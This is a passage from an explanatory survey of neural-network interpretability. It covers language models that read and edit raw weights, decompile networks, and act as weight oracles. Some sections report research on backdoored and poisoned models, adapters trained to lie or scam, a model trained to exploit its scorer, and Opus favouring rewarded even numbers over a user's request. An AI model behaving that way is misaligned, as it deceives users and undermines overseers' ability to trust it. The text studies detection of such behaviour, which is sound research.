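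A second case gives better evidence that the description captured something the model used. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt promised a reward for even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to mention a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activations, although the edit didn't specify which number to choose. However, the model's behaviour in this test was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

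These descriptions cover what the activations represent at one point in one text, so reading one is like reading a program's memory while it runs. They don't explain how the model computed the activations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say. The verbalizer might also infer things that the activations don't contain, and nobody can yet trace a sentence in its description to a particular part of the activations.

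### Precise or readable

Researchers who want to explain large models seem to have to give up either precision or readability. The weights and directions that define a feature are precise, but hardly anyone can read them, while a readable ten-word label would fit many different features. Garbled text that nobody could learn from can allow a better reconstruction than clear sentences, which can be about as useful to a transcoder as a row of zeros.

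Paulo and Belrose hope that better labels will help, and suggest comparing passages from very similar features to find the details that distinguish them. This should reduce false alarms, but every exception makes the label longer, and a label that listed them all could be as hard to read as the weights.

A researcher can also keep both the label and the part of the network it describes, with a link between them, as Biggerstaff and colleagues recommended for software. The label helps a person find the right part, and the part supplies the exact numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand some of the weights their language model uses to predict emotions, and report that the change was predictable. Someone editing weights this way can use a loose label to find them, but still needs an accurate account of what the edit will do elsewhere in the model.

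A loose label is enough for some purposes, provided that someone checks it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language might be Russian, before the text contained any obvious clue. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. They could have found this fault even if many details of the descriptions had been wrong. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with natural-language autoencoders could identify the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

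Some networks do have descriptions that are both short and precise. For example, "the network represents each number as an angle" leads to formulas that predict most of the variation in the modulo-113 network's scores. Sharkey and colleagues cite researchers who tested their interpretation of the curve detectors in an image network by replacing parts of the detectors with simple handmade ones. Some researchers train networks with sparse connections, hoping to make such descriptions easier to find. In an ordinary language model, a label may fail because it is badly written, or because the transcoder has divided the layer into parts that have no short description. Paulo and Belrose's experiment can't distinguish between these causes, since it tested the labels and the transcoder's features together.

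## Language models that read raw weights

Language models can label features from the passages that activate them. In November 2026, several teams instead gave language models the weights and asked what the networks did. Atkinson (2024) had already asked, in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, why researchers don't simply train a model to go from weights to an interpretation, since weights and architecture fully specify a network's behaviour. By late 2026, general-purpose language models could attempt this without special training.

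### Weight-space programming

Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three collaborators published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026, as Hindustan Times reported. They use "weight-space programming" to mean having a general-purpose language model read or write a network's weights directly, guided by a description in ordinary language, without adjusting them step by step as training does. Their main results came from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

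Ahmed (2026) summarises the post in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Given the weights of four small networks, Astra named the games they played: Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway. It also wrote game-playing networks from scratch and repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights, Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016%, and the model's score on the maths test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

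These experiments had different rules. In the game-naming test, Astra saw the weights and some notes on their format, and had to answer without running any code. When it wrote a network to play Go, it could run the network up to 50 times. In the language-model experiments it could use Python, and with Qwen it could also run the model. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, credit the software developer Matthew Honnibal with pointing out that the post's claim of "natively" reading weights covers all these setups. The differences matter because, as Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) explain in *WeightBench*, anyone who can run a network without limit may find a successful edit by trial and error, without reasoning about the weights.

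### What the edit to Qwen fixed

Before the edit, Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. According to a Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), 93% of its answers on MATH-500 reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra traced the problem to a direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19. Adjusting that direction cut the share to 33.1%. The business magazine Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours and that Astra tested its hypotheses on maths problems.

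Finishing more answers is enough to explain Qwen's higher score, even if the model got no better at maths. Before the edit, about 7% of its answers stayed within the limit and 7.9% were correct. Afterwards, about 67% stayed within it and 48.1% were correct. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeated itself, but got no significant gain. Gemma's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single source that an edit could remove. Goworek and colleagues cite another critic, Curtis Pyke, who found that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply under other settings for choosing each next token.

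The edit is still evidence about Qwen's mechanism, because changing the direction reduced the repetition. But someone could find and remove the cause of a loop without knowing how Qwen solves an equation.

Marasini and colleagues built a benchmark of 42 tasks that limits how often a language model can run the network it is studying. In some tasks, the model must determine whether a fault is blocking a skill, such as Qwen's maths, or the network never learned it. Three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50 out of 1 on these tasks, about the same as guessing. Models did much better at reading small networks, where the best, GPT-6.1-sol, scored 0.93. Each model had only one or two attempts at a task, and runs that broke or seemed to break the rules scored zero until someone reviewed them.

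### Naming games from the first layer

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the experiments. They gave each of the four game networks to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 three times. Both models named the game correctly all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their answers must have depended on the arrangement of the weights.

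In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reported success with a much smaller model. Goworek and colleagues found that model less reliable. It named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when they shuffled the weights.

Much of the information is in the first layer. The networks receive each game as a 10 × 10 grid, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The prompt identifies these inputs, so each first-layer weight corresponds to a known kind of object in a known square. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so weights whose input is always zero stay at their small starting values. In Breakout, the player is a paddle that moves only along the bottom row, and the player weights are large only in that row.

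Sean Goedecke, another critic, used a few lines of code to turn the first layer into a heatmap. The heatmap can show a person the paddle's row in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man. It is redocumentation, because the code produces it from the weights by a fixed rule. Only someone who already knows the game can recognise Pac-Man in it.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original post and showed each to Astra three times.

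| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing | The nine holes, the danger in some of them, and the game's name | That doing nothing hits a mole |
| A falling asteroid tries to land on a spaceship that shoots at it | The target on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the hazards |
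| A shooter on the middle row fires by choosing "up" or "down" | The player's row and, in one run, the shooting | The shooting in the other two runs, and that missed shots wrap around the screen |

Astra got the layouts from the weights, not from memory. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network had trained only briefly and used six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. It was less reliable at naming the games. It called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs, although it described where things were and how they moved almost exactly. In the one run where it worked out that the player in the shooter game could shoot, it reasoned that "up" and "down" had strong weights even though the player never left the middle row. That inference went beyond the layout, and Astra gave it 64% confidence.

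### Decompiling a network that a language model wrote

Astra's own Breakout network gave a very different result. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to separately translate it into Python. Both had the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

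The programs also described the same steps. Two units detect the ball's direction. Four others compute where it will land, allowing for bounces, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Astra had described this design when it wrote the network, so the researchers could compare the recovered explanation with the designer's own, which they couldn't do for a trained network because no such account exists.

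The results for worse networks suggest that the two models probably read the weights rather than writing a sensible Breakout strategy from memory. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written a Breakout network that scored 1 point, and the decompiled programs reproduced its choices, including its mistakes. In another test, Astra and Opus 5.5 received no information about the game but still wrote programs that matched the outputs of Astra's network, and Opus 5.5 correctly identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

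Astra's network is unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses six of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of its weights are also very large, which makes units behave like switches. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The table shows the output of a unit that applies tanh for two weights, one typical of a trained Breakout network and one in the range that Astra used.

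| Input | Output with a weight of 0.08 | Output with a weight of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.08 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

"If the input is positive" describes the unit with the large weight almost completely, but with the small weight the exact value of the input matters, so a program would have to keep the arithmetic. Researchers had previously built tools that compile programs into weights, and Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra does something similar. Astra devises a strategy and turns it into switches, which another model can then turn back into a strategy.

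*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), in which language models write networks to steer a real tractor, contrasts these networks with a trained one, where "no one can explain why a single number has its value". Unlike a trained network, Astra's network began as a program, and most of its weights are zero. Goworek and colleagues report exact decompilations only for networks that language models wrote, so it is unclear which of these differences matters more.

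Another test suggests that the program matters. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short list of rules. Its networks were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82% accuracy, and training the same architecture gives about 97%. If Astra can't write down rules that do what the trained network does, it is unlikely to find such rules by reading the weights.

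### Spotting an altered language model

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might audit other models without running them. Goworek and colleagues tested this by giving Astra the weights of two models or two adapters and asking which was poisoned or malicious. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra could read the files but couldn't run code. The last column shows the chance of doing at least as well by guessing.

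| What the researchers had done | Astra's correct choices | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed poisoned examples into a model's whole training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Added poisoned examples only at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Trained an adapter to lie or to run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Trained an adapter to misbehave after a secret keyword | 30 of 64 | 73% |

In the first two rows, the poisoned model had learned to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra never found the keyword, described the gibberish or worked out what the malicious adapters did. In the first case, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained embeddings in one model but not in the other, and suggested that those tokens were the trigger. The difference was real, but it probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. All 10 correct choices concerned the same pair of models, so they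 show that Astra was consistent on one case but not that it would succeed on others.

Someone could use a reader like this to choose which of two models to investigate, but they would have to start from scratch to learn what the altered model will do or how to repair it.

### Correct arithmetic and the wrong names

Ahmed tested Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. Opus received every weight as text, without tools, class names or the dataset's name. It correctly estimated that one network had stopped after about three training steps. The clue came from batch normalisation, which rescales activations using a running estimate of their variance. With the usual settings, the estimate starts at 1 and keeps nine-tenths of its old value at each step, so 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value is left after three steps. Many of the network's estimates were near 0.729.

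Opus was much less reliable when it had to identify what the images showed. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs with six classes of animals and four of vehicles. The usual numbering puts the vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Opus found this grouping in the signs of the output weights and named the dataset. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which doesn't change the network's accuracy as long as the labels are renumbered to match.

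| Output | Class after Ahmed's change | Class in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Opus correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 now belonged together. But it claimed the groups matched the usual order, and it was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For instance, it mistook the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse. A reader who had traced the features back to the pixels could have recognised vehicles however the outputs were numbered.

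Another network sorted satellite images into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Opus mistook it for a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, but labelled that output "frog" when it stood for trees. It also correctly found a strong link between the outputs for buildings and roads, but labelled them "cat" and "dog".

Ahmed's evidence is limited because most tests, including the one with renumbered outputs, ran only once, and all of them used the same language model and small networks. The question in the renumbering test also encouraged Opus to name a well-known dataset, although a later version used for the satellite network removed most of that encouragement. Following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible in a single reply, so the results don't show what Opus could do with a calculator. In several answers, Opus acknowledged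 that it had examined only some of the weights in the middle layers.

These errors resemble design recovery with the wrong domain knowledge. Opus found a pattern in the weights and then chose a concept from a familiar set of photographs. Biggerstaff's tool DM-TAO could find only the concepts in its domain model. A large language model can draw on far more concepts, but it still has to pick the right domain. Rugaber wanted software maintainers to check such expectations against the code, but Opus could do little to check "frog" because it couldn't run the network or see an image.

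Hindustan Times reports a related view from Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, who thinks Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. This fits one detail in the original post, where Astra multiplied weight matrices to find the parts of small language models that copy earlier text, using a method from Elhage and colleagues that was not in the prompt. Borrowing a method is less risky than borrowing a name, though, because the answer still comes from the weights.

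### When names don't matter

A language model can read a trained network correctly without recognising a familiar domain. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients. They planted relationships between made-up laboratory values and the risk of death, so medical knowledge was no help. In one case, the risk rose only once a value passed 6. Without tools, the language model Astra recovered the planted relationships in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights.

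Liu and Yang also rewrote two even smaller networks without changing what they computed. They reordered the hidden units and reversed the signs of the weights into and out of half of those units. The two reversals cancel out because the networks used tanh, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Astra's estimates of the planted effects barely changed, from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other. The estimates therefore depended on the function each network computed rather than on the order and signs of its weights.

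Without tools, Astra became unreliable when the network had 3,457 weights. It wrote that it couldn't do the calculations it had planned, and instead described how the network behaved around one typical patient. With a tool for running calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the tool gave it access only to the network's predictions, not its weights.

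Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered rather than access to the weights. The conclusion is convincing for their task, which was to describe how predictions depend on inputs. It doesn't apply to questions about internal steps, because networks that make the same predictions can compute them in different ways.

Together with the Breakout result, these experiments suggest that a language model can fairly reliably recover a program that someone put into the weights or a simple numerical relationship between named inputs. In the other cases, it tended to find real patterns and then explain them with whatever it had memorized.

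### Models trained to read weights

A "weight oracle" is a language model trained to answer questions about another network's weights. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* lists some of the difficulties. Training needs examples of networks with correct interpretations, and nobody has a collection of fully interpreted models. The oracle should also give the same answer when the weights are rewritten without changing the network's behaviour. Large models also don't fit in a context window. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has eight billion weights but can read only 131,072 tokens at a time.

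Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, avoided these problems by using transformers with only about 2,000 weights. They trained a language model with three billion parameters to predict such a transformer's output from its weights and an input. When the model had to work through a whole feedforward layer at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which it could reach by ignoring that layer's weights. Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into five steps and left the nonlinear parts to ordinary code, and accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. The language model had learned to simulate the transformers by doing their multiplications, rather than to interpret them.

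In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues trained an oracle on networks with harmless faults to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons. They then tested it on networks with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. None of the training networks had a backdoor. Given a random backdoored network and a random clean one, the oracle rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 93% of the time for the main type of backdoor, and 81% of the time for a mixture of four types. It did worst, at 74%, on backdoors that bypass the usual route through attention. Kabra and colleagues say that the oracle detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not its mechanism.

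They also tried initializing the second oracle with parts of the first, which could already simulate transformers. Its score on the mixture fell from 81% to 73%. Practice at simulation helped it answer a few questions about attention but made it worse at many others. This is one result on tiny networks, but it suggests that being able to run a network's calculations doesn't automatically make a reader better at noticing what is unusual about it.

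### Understanding in terms no human shares

Suppose a future oracle could answer any question about a network, including what each possible edit would do, but nobody could put its reasoning into words. This oracle would pass some of the tests of understanding in earlier sections. Sharkey and colleagues ask whether someone can use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict and control it, and their definition doesn't require that knowledge to be in human terms. Wilkenfeld asks whether a description compresses information into a form the mind can use, and a machine that can hold a million cases in memory could use forms that no person can.

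Correct answers alone wouldn't establish this kind of understanding, because an oracle could get them by running the network, as Kabra and colleagues' first oracle more or less did. A better test would limit the oracle to far less computation than running the network on every relevant input would take, and would include questions about edits and networks it hadn't been trained on. The second oracle passes a small part of this test, since it recognised signs of backdoors it hadn't been trained on.

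There is little evidence so far that machine readers use concepts that people lack. Kabra and colleagues found that their oracle's activations separated clean networks from backdoored ones. The separation followed quantities that researchers already use, such as the strength of certain attention weights and how far a matrix is dominated by a single direction. Most of Astra's and Opus's mistakes came from applying human concepts where they didn't belong.

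People may still be able to learn a concept that is unfamiliar to them. Networks that multiply modulo a prime looked disorganised until someone tried discrete logarithms, which any student can learn. A concept would be out of reach only if every useful statement of it were too long or too complicated for a person to work with. Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders came close to this by producing garbled descriptions that the reconstructor could use but no human reader could.

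Someone who relied on such an oracle would have its answers without an explanation. They could judge it by its record, as people judge a weather forecast, or try to interpret the oracle itself, which is a much larger network than the ones it reads. They could also ask it for something they can check without following its reasoning. The Breakout programs were checkable in this way, because even someone who couldn't read Python could compare the programs' moves with the network's in 49,189 game states.

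## Where the software comparison fails for learned models

Engineers who recover a program's design usually assume that somebody designed the program, kept its parts separate, and had words for what the parts do. These assumptions hold for the Breakout network that one language model wrote and others decompiled, but any of them may not hold for a network whose weights came from training.

### Functions without a designer

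Cross describes complete design recovery as reconstructing the programmer's decisions, including the alternatives they rejected. Nobody made such decisions about the weights of a trained network. For example, no programmer decided that a car detector in an image network should respond to windows above wheels, so there are no programmer's reasons to reconstruct.

Biologists also study things nobody designed, yet they talk confidently about what organs are for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. On one common account, pumping is its function because animals whose hearts pumped well had more surviving offspring, whereas the noise made no difference. This history explains why animals have hearts. Training is loosely similar. It changes the weights in directions that lower the loss, so if a unit's activity helped to lower the loss, that partly explains why the unit has its present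 weights.

This account also separates functions from side effects. Suppose training had produced the six weights of the small network that computes the absolute difference between x and y. The sum h1 + h2 is the output, so training would have shaped it directly. The signed difference h1 − h2 never affects the output, so it is more like a side effect, such as the noise a heart makes.

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that dividing a trained system into pieces fails to show how it works as a whole. They say AI researchers should borrow the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to uncover functional organisation.

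Biology also gives a reason for caution, because natural selection leaves by-products and leftovers. In the modulo-113 network, removing every wave outside the key frequencies from the scores lowered the loss, so those waves affected the output without doing anything useful. A software maintainer can usually assume that a piece of code is there for a purpose, even if a forgotten one, but someone studying a trained network can't assume that about its parts.

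Many old programs have no available designer either, which is one reason engineers need design recovery. An analyst can work out that the calendar program counts days without learning who wrote it. The analyst can't find out why the programmer chose a loop over a formula, but a maintainer can often do without that answer. The lack of a designer may therefore matter less than the lack of clues. After programmers leave a company, their code still contains variable names, comments and habits that other programmers share, while training leaves nothing like these in a model's weights.

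### Several features in the same units

Programmers keep the parts of a program separate so that someone can change one without breaking another. Training lowers a network's loss, so it favors an untangled network only if that network also has a lower loss. Sparse autoencoders assume superposition, the hypothesis that networks store features in shared units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary "dense" network, whose weights are nearly all nonzero, approximates a much larger, untangled one.

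Superposition affects what a single weight means. In the earlier example, a layer stores three features, A, B and C, in two activations, and their directions have first coordinates of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Suppose a unit in the next layer reads only the first activation, with a weight of 2. If A is active with strength 1, it adds 2 to that unit's sum, while B or C at the same strength would add −1. The weight therefore connects all three features to the unit, and a researcher who sets it to zero to cut off A also cuts off B and C. "A excites this unit" is a true description of the weight, but someone who relied on it would not expect B to lower the unit's sum.

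This is the opposite of what a maintainer hopes to find in a program, where each variable normally has its own place in memory.

### Training for separate parts

If shared units are the problem, researchers can discourage sharing during training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers trained to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

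Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse.

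In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other small parts) and nine connections:

1. In an early layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string.
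3. A positive value there leads the model to write a double mark, and a negative value leads it to write a single one.

The circuit is about as readable as a short program, although the researchers had to supply the names. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could trace such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

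A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Anyone who knows this can predict that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, which is lower than the 0.1 for a single open bracket in 10 tokens.

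When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, the model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, which predicted errors the researchers hadn't used to find it, including errors in networks they hadn't analyzed.

However, Gao and colleagues chose these circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. In harder tasks, the models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also have other functions.

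Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

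It is also unclear how much of a sparse model is readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. But in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, Gao (2025) acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated.

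These experiments show that training doesn't have to produce tangled parts. But they involve training a new network, which is little help to someone who needs to understand an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a particular dense model and back. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. The two models evidently hold matching information at those points, but they could still differ in how they compute it.

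### Concepts without names

Even a part with only one job might respond to something people have no word for. Biggerstaff's example of reserving an airline seat avoids this problem because the programmer and the maintainer both know what a seat is.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the assumption that interpretability researchers would need to make here, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It concerns an intelligence with "implicit explanatory knowledge", meaning roughly that it has learned explanations without putting them into words. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for its behaviour, and the weak version is that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both apply only to systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde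 and Jaburi leave for later work to define.

They think networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. But in their view, extracting an explanation achieves the aim of mechanistic interpretability only if a person can also understand it. They therefore call the truth of the weak version a "load-bearing question" for the field. If the weak version is false, researchers who try to explain networks to people will face obstacles that no better method could remove.

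The principle is modelled on an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, who compares explanation to computation. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Similarly, perhaps any being that can understand explanations at all can understand every explanation. But the fact about computers doesn't support the claim about understanding, because a person with enough time and paper could do all of a language model's arithmetic by hand and still have no idea how it works. The claim about understanding needs its own argument, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a proof is still to come.

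They accept that a disproof, or a strong enough argument, should lead researchers to consider changing direction. One such disproof would show that every accurate description of some important behaviour is too long for anyone to use. Repeated failure to find a description is weaker evidence, because the researchers may lack the right concept, as they did for modular multiplication before someone tried discrete logarithms.

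The principle would be hard to refute as worded. If nobody could understand a behaviour, a defender could reply that the behaviour isn't important or that the system is outside the class. The principle will be testable only when somebody says beforehand how to decide which behaviours are important and which systems are in the class.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what researchers can learn from plentiful data when they don't start with the right concepts. Many neuroscientists hoped that much larger datasets would reveal how the brain processes information, but there was no known answer to check the results against. Jonas and Kording therefore applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulation of a classic microprocessor. Engineers understand this kind of chip at every level, and the simulation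 let the researchers run any experiment they liked.

The methods found structure in the data but didn't recover the organisation that an engineer would describe. In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still run each of three video games. Some transistors were essential for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. A transistor does the same simple job whatever the program, for example as part of a circuit that adds numbers, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might call these "Donkey Kong transistors".

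A researcher could make the same mistake with the small network. Suppose they test it on two tasks. In one, x is a parent's age and y is their child's, and in the other the order is reversed. Deleting h1 ruins the first task and leaves the second intact, while deleting h2 does the opposite. The researcher might conclude that h1 is the "parent-first unit". The experimental result is correct, but the label wouldn't explain what h1 does when the network compares two house prices. A better description, "how far x exceeds y", requires the concept of subtraction, which doesn't come from the deletions.

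So a complete record of a system and unlimited experiments aren't enough to produce an explanation. Engineers can explain the chip with concepts such as "adder" and "register", so the study doesn't show that it is beyond understanding. But the methods missed the chip's organisation even though it had designers, separate parts and an established vocabulary, which makes it harder to blame the difficulty of interpreting networks entirely on training.

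### Understanding the recipe instead of the weights

If researchers can't find concepts for the trained weights, other facts about the network may not give them understanding either. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that researchers can know every connection of an artificial network, the behaviour of each neuron, the learning rule and every training example. Even then, what it would mean to understand the network remains an open question.

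In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people best understand networks through how they develop. Fewer than 100 lines of code can specify the architecture, objective and learning rule of a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand all three. But training produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody they know feels they grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

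The argument depends on how far a description can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go that well. Any short list would leave out many less common rules that still affect the quality of play.

Recognising objects and using language are harder to describe compactly, because they require so much arbitrary knowledge. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No principle implies these facts, so a full description of a system that knows them has to list them. Lillicrap and Kording add that, when they wrote, researchers couldn't easily shrink networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 free parameters, and that even those networks were unreadable.

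Lillicrap and Kording also consider a comparison with gases. A physicist can summarise the motion of countless molecules by temperature and pressure, so perhaps a few quantities could summarise a brain or a network. This works for some networks. For example, the 2015 paper includes a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe its state. Lillicrap and Kording reply that gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces from as far back as birth. A short summary might still help with simple functions, such as eye movements, but they expect it to fail where the world itself has no short description.

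There is also a practical argument. Someone who has only the weights can use the network for its existing task, while someone who knows the training recipe can change it and train networks for other tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian support this argument, since their cause lay in the training data.

The obvious objection is that the recipe doesn't explain what one particular network learned. The recipe for the modulo-113 network includes nothing about waves, let alone the five key frequencies, and a different random start can lead to different frequencies. Two language models can also share the same code, including the architecture, objective and learning rule, yet differ because poisoned examples gave one of them a hidden behaviour. Identifying that behaviour requires examining the data, the weights or the model's responses, and the data is often unavailable. Even in the Russian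 case, the researchers needed descriptions of the model's activations to know where to look.

Lillicrap and Kording could accept most of this. They say where understanding is possible for now, and allow that someone may later find an "intermediate language" for trained networks. They suggest that a useful one would let people write a strong image recogniser or Go player without training it. By that standard, progress is uneven. GPT-6 Astra could write a good network for Breakout but not for handwritten digits.

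### Whether full reverse engineering is a sensible aim

In 2025, compression became part of a dispute about the goals of interpretability research. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that networks are complex systems like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they say, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model instead.

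Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression loses unusual cases. A model needs much of its complexity for situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the situations where it is dangerous. They prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons rather than trace individual circuits. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part.

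Their point about simpler models is weaker than it sounds, because trained networks can be much larger than they need to be. The embedding table of the modulo-113 network alone holds 14,464 numbers, for a task whose rule can be written in 15 characters. Someone who understands such a network may well be able to build a simpler or better one. The argument is stronger for language models, which have to store many arbitrary facts. Even there, a researcher can explain how a model closes a quoted string without listing the unrelated facts it stores.

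*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a more direct test of how far full understanding can go. The task for one family of these networks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC treats an explanation as a way to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on samples.

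ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting surprise in bits. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, since both signs were equally likely. Any accuracy that remains unexplained adds to the total. ARC calls an understanding full if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

The smallest network ARC discusses has 10 weights and handles two numbers. Its explanation costs about 40 bits:

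| What the researchers had to check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which input counts for more in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the inputs count almost exactly equally in two other regions | 22 |

ARC considers this a plausible match for the optimisation involved. The analysis also showed how to build a version by hand that never makes a mistake. Like h1 and h2, its two hidden units hold how far each number exceeds the other. For the numbers 3 and 5, they hold 0 and 2, and the network scores the first position 2 and the second −2, so it picks the 3.

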